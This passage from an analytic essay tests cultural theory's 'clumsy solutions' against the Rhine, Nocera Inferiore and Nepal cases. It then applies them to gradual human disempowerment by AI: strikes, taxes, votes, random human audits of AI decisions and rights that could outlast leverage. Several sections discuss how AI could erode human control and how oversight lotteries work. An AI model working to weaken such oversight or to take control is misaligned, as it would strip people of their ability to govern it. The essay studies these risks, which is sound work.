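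Verweij has also given two explanations of the case. The 2000 article relies on the history of each region's institutions. A book by Verweij from the same year uses cultural theory, which the article doesn't, and so does *The remarkable restoration of the Rhine* (Verweij 2017). The two explanations may be compatible, but facts that fit both are weak evidence for one over the other.

The measurements are disputed too. Durfee (2002), in *When the Natural World Presents Facts to Political Theorists*, objects that lakes behave differently from rivers. Water takes a few weeks to travel down the Rhine but stays in Lake Superior for about 170 years, and many of the lakes' toxic chemicals arrive through the air. Durfee adds that for one family of pollutants, polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, recent loads were the same in the Rhine and the Great Lakes.

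Verweij (2002), in *Rejoinder*, answers that the study compared what companies discharged, not how clean the water was. That answers much of the criticism, but only half of the comparison rests on discharge reports. European companies didn't publish theirs, so Verweij inferred their discharges from the river's water quality. The percentages also cover somewhat different chemicals. Verweij also corrected an error that Durfee had missed. In the mid-1980s the Rhine already met the standards of the early 1990s for 14 of 22 pollutants, not 18 as the article had stated. Even with the corrected figure, the companies had gone further than the law required.

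The finding that Rhine companies did more is probably right. But Verweij notes in the same reply that both clean-ups are reputed to be highly successful, even exemplary. The comparison is between a good result and a better one, so it does not support the claim that leaving out a solidarity inevitably leads to failure.

### Nocera Inferiore and Nepal

In Nocera Inferiore, the Italian town with the landslide problem, researchers based the process on cultural theory from the start, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether it was clumsy. They first used interviews and a public questionnaire to find out how people saw the risk. Experts then drew up options for each view, all within a fixed budget. The residents agreed on much of what to do even though they never agreed on what the problem was, which is what cultural theorists say should happen.

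The residents reached their compromise in 2011, but construction began only in 2018. weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy* gives 2012 to 2018 as the dates of the tendering process. The delay may have had more to do with Italian public procurement than with the plan. The process shows that people with conflicting views can agree on a plan, but with no similar town that went through ordinary planning to compare, we can't tell whether this plan protects them better than one engineers would have drawn up alone. Thompson also helped write the main study of the process.

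Scolobig, Pellizzoni and Bianchizza (2016), in *Public Participation and Trade-offs in Flood Risk Mitigation*, compared how two other Italian towns, both in the Alps, made decisions about floods, one of them through a structured process with citizens. They did not design the study to test clumsiness, and they say people still debate how far formal participation guarantees good outcomes.

Cultural theorists also cite Nepal, where the World Bank withdrew from a large dam project, Arun III, in 1995. Campaigners had opposed the dam, and some Nepali engineers had argued that smaller plants would be cheaper. The theorists say that a variety of smaller schemes by public and private developers replaced a hierarchical plan, and that the country was better off. Several such plants did open over the next few years, but by the late 2000s Nepal had power cuts of up to 16 hours a day in the dry season,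 and in 2018 work began on an even larger dam at the same site. The case looks much less like a success in 2009 than in 2002. But civil war and poor management contributed to the shortage, so the shortage doesn't show that the original dam was the right choice either.

### Which procedures produce clumsy solutions

If clumsy solutions do work better, governments need to know how to arrive at them. Ney and Verweij examined 17 widely used procedures for making decisions about wicked problems, to see which could start a dialogue suited to questions on which scientists are uncertain and people's values conflict. They judged six most likely to succeed and seven least likely. Another four "almost" met the criteria, and Ney and Verweij suggest ways to improve them.

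The ranking's criteria came from cultural theory, so a procedure did well if its design gave the different solidarities room to organise and argue in their own ways. The scores did not take into account how the resulting policies turned out. The ranking is therefore a forecast of which procedures will work better, and it is useful because someone could test it by following decisions made under the top six and the bottom seven to see which policies last longer. Until then, the ranking shows which procedures fit the theory, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

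### Why a collection of successes proves little

Cultural theorists have tended to pick cases whose outcomes they already knew. The Rhine was famous as a success before Verweij explained it, and Kyoto was already in trouble when Thompson and Verweij used it as a warning. In 2006 Verweij and colleagues wrote that they would "illustrate" their claims with global warming, which is accurate, because the case doesn't test them.

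Suppose there are 100 clumsy policies and 100 elegant ones, and half of each succeed, so clumsiness makes no difference. A researcher who looks for clumsy successes and elegant failures will still find 50 of each, enough to make it seem that clumsy policies work better. Counting the 50 clumsy failures and 50 elegant successes as well would correct that impression.

Hindsight can also affect how researchers classify a policy. Suppose a researcher who knows how the same 200 policies turned out misreads one in five of the elegant successes as clumsy and one in five of the clumsy failures as elegant. The "clumsy" group now contains 60 successes and 40 failures, and the "elegant" group has the reverse. The two groups had equal success rates before, but honest mistakes have created a gap of 20 percentage points.

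Such misreadings are easy because there is no agreed measure of clumsiness. Kyoto let countries trade emission permits and earn credits from projects abroad, which American negotiators had wanted because markets would lower the cost. Yet critics in the tradition say the treaty neglected individualists. Thompson and Verweij would say that Kyoto still did nothing to get inventors competing to make clean energy cheap. Another reader could just as reasonably call it a clumsy treaty that disappointed.

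Some elegant policies have worked. Breakthrough Institute's *Undoing Global Warming* mentions France's nuclear programme as a case of rapid decarbonisation. The government launched it in 1974 with little debate in parliament and continued despite large protests, and within about 15 years nuclear power supplied roughly three quarters of the country's electricity. This looks like an almost purely hierarchical policy. The aim was to depend less on imported oil, so cultural theorists might say the problem was tame. They say the same about the hole in the ozone layer, which governments dealt with through a binding global treaty. But if any problem that an elegant policy solves is called tame, no elegant success can count as evidence against their theory.

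Some of the praise comes from outside the tradition. Verweij and colleagues quote Arild Underdal, a political scientist who chaired the scientific committee of an international research programme on environmental change. He called the approach one of "two main cures" for climate change and suggested that it might prove the more effective. They also list public agencies that use the theory, including the US Environmental Protection Agency. Underdal's opinion deserves some weight. The agencies' use of the theory shows that officials find it helpful, but not that it improved their policies.

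### A study that would settle it

Researchers would have to classify policies before anyone knew how they turned out. They could take every major environmental rule that a group of governments adopted in one year, so that nobody could leave out the awkward cases. For each rule, they would score how it treated the hierarchical, individualist and egalitarian objections:

- 0 if nobody raised the objection in the process
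- 1 if officials heard it
- 2 if they gave a reply that addressed it
- 3 if they changed the rule because of it

The rule's overall score should be the lowest of the three, because a total would hide exclusion. Scores of 3, 3 and 0 add up to the same total as three 2s. Two people would score each rule separately, and at least one of them should have no stake in the theory. If they often disagreed, that would also be a finding to report.

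The researchers would also have to define success in advance. They could measure whether a rule is still in force after ten years, or whether the problem has shrunk. Bad policies can last a long time, particularly if every interested party gets something out of them.

The Rhine, one Italian town and one treaty are too few cases to show whether clumsy policies succeed more often than elegant ones. If half of elegant policies succeed and 70% of clumsy ones do, researchers would need about 93 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 60% of clumsy policies succeed, they would need nearly 390 of each.

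Even a large sample could be misleading, because governments may find it easier to include everyone when the parties already mostly agree. A national government could avoid this problem by randomly assigning half of the towns at risk from landslides to use the procedure from Nocera Inferiore, while the other half plan in the usual way. This experiment would take years and cost a fair amount, but less than building the wrong defences.

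### What carries over to AI

Researchers have an unusual chance to do the first kind of study on AI policy, because nobody yet knows how the laws in California, New York and Illinois will turn out. They could score the laws now, from the records of hearings and amendments, and publish the scores before the results are in. The few laws on frontier AI are too small a sample, but researchers could also score the many state bills on AI in hiring, insurance and public services.

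Clumsy solutions to disempowerment by AI would first require a way to measure human influence. On the Rhine, water companies tested the river continuously at many points, so they could detect pollution even though factories didn't report it. No one has an equivalent test for human influence. Until governments publish regular figures for the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, a policy could please everybody while people's influence kept shrinking.

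Renewable energy is the clearest success in climate policy, but it may be the least applicable to AI. It spread because it became cheaper than fossil fuels, so even companies that cared nothing about the climate bought it. Handing decisions to AI keeps getting cheaper, while paying a human reviewer does not. Subsidies and competition therefore won't make it profitable to keep people in charge of decisions unless they also raise what companies pay for leaving people out.

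AI also differs from these cases in how fast it changes. Kyoto took more than seven years to come into force, and Nocera Inferiore waited about as long between its compromise and the first construction work. The mountain was still much the same by then, but an AI policy that took seven years to put into practice would apply to systems and workplaces its designers had never seen.

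## Can clumsy solutions work if AI weakens the voices they need?

Within seven years, the people who negotiated an AI policy might also lose the power that got them into the negotiations. Cultural theorists have not had to worry much about this, because they expect excluded groups to fight back. Thompson and Verweij write that in democracies "dissenting voices will eventually force their way into the policy process". Their examples include the protests at the World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle and the riots at the G8 summit in Genoa.

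People can force their way in only if they have leverage. In Seattle in 1999, protesters had it because they could fill the streets and keep delegates from reaching the opening ceremony. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would have to act before AI removed their means of acting. How soon that might happen depends on the kind of leverage.

### Strikes and replaceable work

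Suppose a strike costs an employer £1 million a day, and meeting the union's demands would cost £30 million. The employer saves money by settling if it expects the strike to last more than 30 days. If AI can do half of the strikers' work, the strike costs £500,000 a day, and the employer can hold out for 60 days before the strike costs more than settling. If AI can do 90% of the work, the employer can hold out for 300 days, and few households could go that long without wages.

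Workers may keep their leverage after AI takes over part of their work, because the AI's share may not be useful by itself. A port with automated cranes still stops if nobody will unfasten the containers, so the employer depends heavily on the few people who do that. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If leverage follows the same path, unions could be strongest shortly before they lose most of their power.

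AI can also weaken a union without replacing any workers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an analysis of how AI redistributes power, points out that software now sets pay and monitors performance for each worker individually, which breaks up workers' common bargaining position.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly AI is becoming able to replace people. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half had taken more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the newsletter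 Import AI (2026). In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, and about 21% for its nearest rivals. The best score rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, less than one 18-month cycle of the citizens' assemblies that Sahoo proposes.

This does not mean that AI could replace 41% of workers. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, and it covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions. An employer who can't tell which results are good must also pay somebody to check them all. And because the index measures the work of freelancers, who rarely strike and mostly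 had little leverage to begin with, it is a poor guide to what would happen if nurses or dockworkers walked out. But the speed of the change matters to any union with multi-year contracts, such as the American dockworkers' union.

### Taxes, spending and votes

A government funded by its citizens' taxes loses money when they are poor or badly educated, and it relies on most of them paying without being forced. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and wages supply about four fifths of federal revenue. If taxes on AI profits replaced these taxes, the government would have less reason to treat its citizens well.

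*Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing the tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process, compares this future to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in who governs them. This makes the two countries a better illustration of gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence without becoming poor. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but its parliament and courts were strong before the oil money arrived, and it has remained a democracy. One country proves little, but Norway's case suggests that it matters whether strong institutions are in place before the wealth arrives.

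*Position* argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That timing makes sense, but the tax would make governments depend more on AI revenue and less on workers, so it would need to come with stronger political rights.

A boycott does less damage to a company that gets less of its income from households. If one in ten households joins, a company that makes 70% of its sales to households loses 7% of its sales, while one that sells mainly to AI-run businesses and makes only 20% to households loses 2%. Shell gave up its plan for the Brent Spar partly because German motorists could buy their petrol elsewhere. Households still do most of the spending in rich economies, so AI has not yet done much to weaken boycotts.

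Votes look more durable because owning more AI doesn't give anyone more of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to keep the power of AI companies in check. This goes too far, since elected governments have broken up monopolies and banned child labour. But they did so when workers could strike and armies needed recruits, so those reforms don't show what votes can achieve alone.

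The power of a vote also depends on other people's ability to refuse orders. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers might disobey it if it tried to stay. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on the government. Elections could continue, but ministers would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

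People may have other things to withhold, such as their data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that organisations that pool many people's data would have bargaining power that individuals lack. This could work for new medical records or expert knowledge, but not for the public text that AI companies have already collected.

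Land and electricity seem more promising, because AI needs them even if it doesn't need workers. A member of North Carolina's AI council suggested to Gaikwad and colleagues that a town could accept a data centre on one condition: "I want 10% of all the tokens for free". A town can make that demand as long as the law lets it refuse the data centre.

### Who becomes a fatalist

Thompson and Verweij write that learning is impossible in the world of fatalists, who live under assigned roles and belong to no group. Fatalists can't learn from experience which actions are worth taking, because they see no pattern in nature and have never had a reason to trust anyone.

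That is also why fatalists have no policy voice, since campaigning for a policy only makes sense to someone who thinks it could work. Yet Thompson and Verweij also list "why bother?" among the voices that a clumsy institution must not exclude. Both statements can be true only if the other solidarities can answer that question without a fatalist having to ask it. In the insurance example, the audits would do this by getting money to people who never appealed.

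A courier who works through an app fits the definition well. The app sets her pay, route and penalty for being late, and she works alone, so nobody would stop work to support her. A job applicant rejected everywhere by the same screening software is in much the same position.

Gradual disempowerment would turn the other solidarities into fatalism, though this is an inference that neither Thompson and Verweij nor Kulveit and colleagues make. Individualists need something to bargain with, and if every contract is take-it-or-leave-it, they live under rules somebody else has set. Egalitarian groups whose strikes keep failing will probably lose members. Hierarchists might keep their ranks after software had taken over their decisions, but their superiors would have less reason to protect them.

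Egalitarianism may be harder to destroy than this suggests. Persecuted religious sects have often grown closer because outsiders excluded them, and their members stayed loyal to one another without needing leverage over anyone else. Gradual disempowerment might therefore create more egalitarians than fatalists, at least where people still meet. Researchers could test this by asking workers, before and after their employer automates, whether they agree with Dake's statement that cooperating with others rarely works.

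### Worried or resigned?

In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI affected their lives, and nearly as many felt they had little or no control.

We can't tell from these answers whether people are fatalists, because opponents and fatalists can both dislike what is happening. A pollster would also have to ask whether they thought acting would help. The November 2026 votes against data centres are better evidence that many Americans are not resigned, since the voters acted when local law gave them the chance.

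Officials may be more resigned than the public. One member of North Carolina's council told Gaikwad and colleagues that "it doesn't matter if you like it or not, it's coming either way". They identify this belief as one of four lines of reasoning behind the state's AI plan, along with competition with other states, uncertainty about the future and the need for public trust. The evidence is thin, because it comes from nine interviews in one state and they quote only one person saying that AI is coming regardless.

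However, these officials did plan for AI, making 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a date. They seem to have been fatalists about whether AI would arrive and hierarchists about how to manage it. This is a problem for clumsy solutions because officials decide which questions the public gets to discuss. If they assume that every agency will adopt AI, they may consult people about safeguards without asking whether a benefits office should use it.

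### Control by lottery

Fatalists don't campaign for policies, but "contrived randomness" is a method of control that suits their view of the world. Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, gave it that name in *The Art of the State* (1998), which applied cultural theory to government. An organisation using this method keeps its staff honest by making their working lives unpredictable. It might move them between posts at short notice, require two people who did not choose each other to approve a payment, or inspect their work on random days. Staff will find it hard to plan a fraud together if they don't know who they will be working with next month.

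Applying this to AI is an inference, though the insurer's random audits and its 5% of claims decided by people already work this way. If a benefits agency had people decide a random 5% of its cases, and its software would wrongly refuse 20 claimants, there is a 36% chance that people would decide none of those 20 cases. If the software would wrongly refuse 100, the chance is only about 0.6%. The agency could also choose by lottery which developer's model handled each case, so that no developer could be sure of influencing a particular decision.

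This protects people who have no leverage, because nobody has to complain before a person looks at the case. But someone still has to run the lottery honestly and act on what the reviewers find. Staff who are constantly moved around also never work together for long, so they are unlikely to form a group that could resist a bad order. An organisation that relied heavily on this method might therefore produce more fatalists.

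### Leaving the niches that machines fill

One reason Perri 6 gave in 2001 for not fearing an AI takeover was that machines would face collective-action problems. They would have to cooperate to take over, and cooperation is difficult when each party would gain by leaving the work to the others.

That may be true of agents that belong to rival companies, but it is less reassuring for a single system with many parts. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of a larger task. Gradual disempowerment also does not require machines to cooperate, because competition leads companies to delegate decisions to AI whether or not their systems can agree.

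Perri 6 also argued that people leave the niches that technology fills. This has often happened. When electronic calculators arrived, for example, people who had done arithmetic for a living found other work. Mazeika and colleagues use the same example to explain why AI may be different. Calculators could not do the new jobs those people took, but an AI system able to do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared. AI is still well short of that, so people do have niches to move to.

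But it also matters which jobs people leave. When a telephone operator became a receptionist, the government still needed its citizens as much as before. If software replaces tax officials, police officers and soldiers, the government loses people who could have refused an order. Those people may find more enjoyable jobs and still have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, though the cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

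If people leave niches to machines, the two may have little to fight over, which eases the fear of a violent contest. But people could still be gradually disempowered by leaving one niche after another, each time for a good reason.

### Whether resistance would come in time

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. He finds this implausible given the historical record. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers will often be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs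 to it. The outcome could also differ between the United States, Europe and China, so disempowerment might not be global.

Jedlička's main idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect a breakthrough in AI, possibly before the breakthrough happens. This is the most hopeful part of the critique, because people who act on a forecast would act while employers and governments still need them. Hollywood writers, dockworkers and local voters have already acted on such forecasts on a small scale.

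The critique is persuasive against any forecast of a smooth decline. It gives reasons to expect resistance, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the textile workers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that people might still lose control permanently.

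A successful revolt might not lead to a clumsy solution either. Thompson and Verweij want opponents to take each other's arguments seriously, and they warn against debates that turn into "a shouting match". Two camps that see each other as enemies are unlikely to answer each other's objections. Groups that bargain before their members become desperate have a better chance of being both heard and answered.

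### Rights that would outlast leverage

Groups that still have leverage could use it to win legal powers that last longer. A union could strike for a law that gives workers a veto over new software, similar to the right German works councils have, instead of for a contract that expires in a few years. While politicians still need their support, voters could insist that citizens' panels get a permanent legal power to block AI contracts.

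The jury is an old example of a right like this. In England, twelve people chosen at random can acquit a defendant even if the judge is certain of the defendant's guilt, and nobody may punish them for it. *The Digital Gorilla* lists jury nullification, in which jurors refuse to apply a law, as one of the people's checks on the state. Jurors have this power whether or not anyone needs their labour or their money.

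Governments seem more willing to give people rights against each other than against the government. Gaikwad and colleagues found that in North Carolina, a person depicted in certain AI-generated sexual images can sue whoever is responsible. Someone who is refused public assistance there can appeal to the county, the state and then the courts, but Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that adds a right to challenge AI's part in the decision. A claimant who doesn't know that the agency used AI has little reason to raise the matter. To close this gap, legislators would have to create a right to be told about the use of AI and a right to a human decision before the agency lost the staff who could make such decisions.

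A later legislature could repeal these rights, and the people they protect might by then have nothing to withhold, so others would have to defend the rights for them. Judges, election officials, police officers and soldiers could refuse unlawful orders, which is a reason to keep people in those jobs even when AI could do the work more cheaply. But competition between states, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, would push governments to replace them with AI, particularly in the armed forces.

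Companies and shareholders might help as well, since they will still need independent courts to enforce their contracts. If the same courts and constitution also protected citizens' vetoes, attacking those vetoes would be riskier for a government. This is speculative, and powerful groups can keep the rights they need and let other people lose theirs. In the American South before the 1960s, for example, courts enforced contracts and property rights while states kept most Black citizens from voting.

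Regular use would make the vetoes harder to remove quietly. A panel that reviews contracts every year has members, staff and a public record, so people would notice if it stopped meeting. Legislators could also require a referendum to abolish it, though this would help only if people still counted the votes and officials still obeyed the result.
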